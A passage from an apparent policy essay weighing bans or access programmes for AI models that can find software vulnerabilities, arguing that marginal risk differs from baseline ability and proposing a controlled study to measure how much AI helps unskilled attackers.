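The water company is the hardest case because a ban would remove the tool its engineers need as well as the one its attackers need. An access programme would suit the company best, provided it admitted the engineers and kept out the attackers. All four verdicts also assume that attackers would obey the ban or be unable to evade it, which is doubtful when they can download a capable open-weight model.

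Confusing the two comparisons leads to bad arguments. A developer might argue that users should have the model because expert hackers can already find such flaws. The hackers' ability may show that a ban would prevent little harm, but it doesn't show that users need AI, and the shop doesn't need it. A campaigner might reply that companies audited their software for decades without AI, but that doesn't show how much AI would help an unskilled criminal.

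Whether someone could do a job without AI is also a matter of degree. An attack that takes experts weeks is possible without AI, but if a model cuts the work to an hour, experts can attempt many more attacks and less skilled people may be able to attempt them too. After the PHP announcement, Pavur (2026), in *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, asked whether people with no special ability could now hack any website with a few well-chosen prompts. Despite rumours that attackers were already using the flaw, Pavur saw no sign of the feared disaster.

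One researcher's impression is weak evidence about how much AI helps unskilled attackers. Constantin reports that websites went offline before the repair was ready, so if few attacks succeeded, the defenders' response may be the reason. To measure marginal risk, researchers would have to give people of similar skill the same target, let only half of them use AI, and compare how many in each group succeeded and how long they took.
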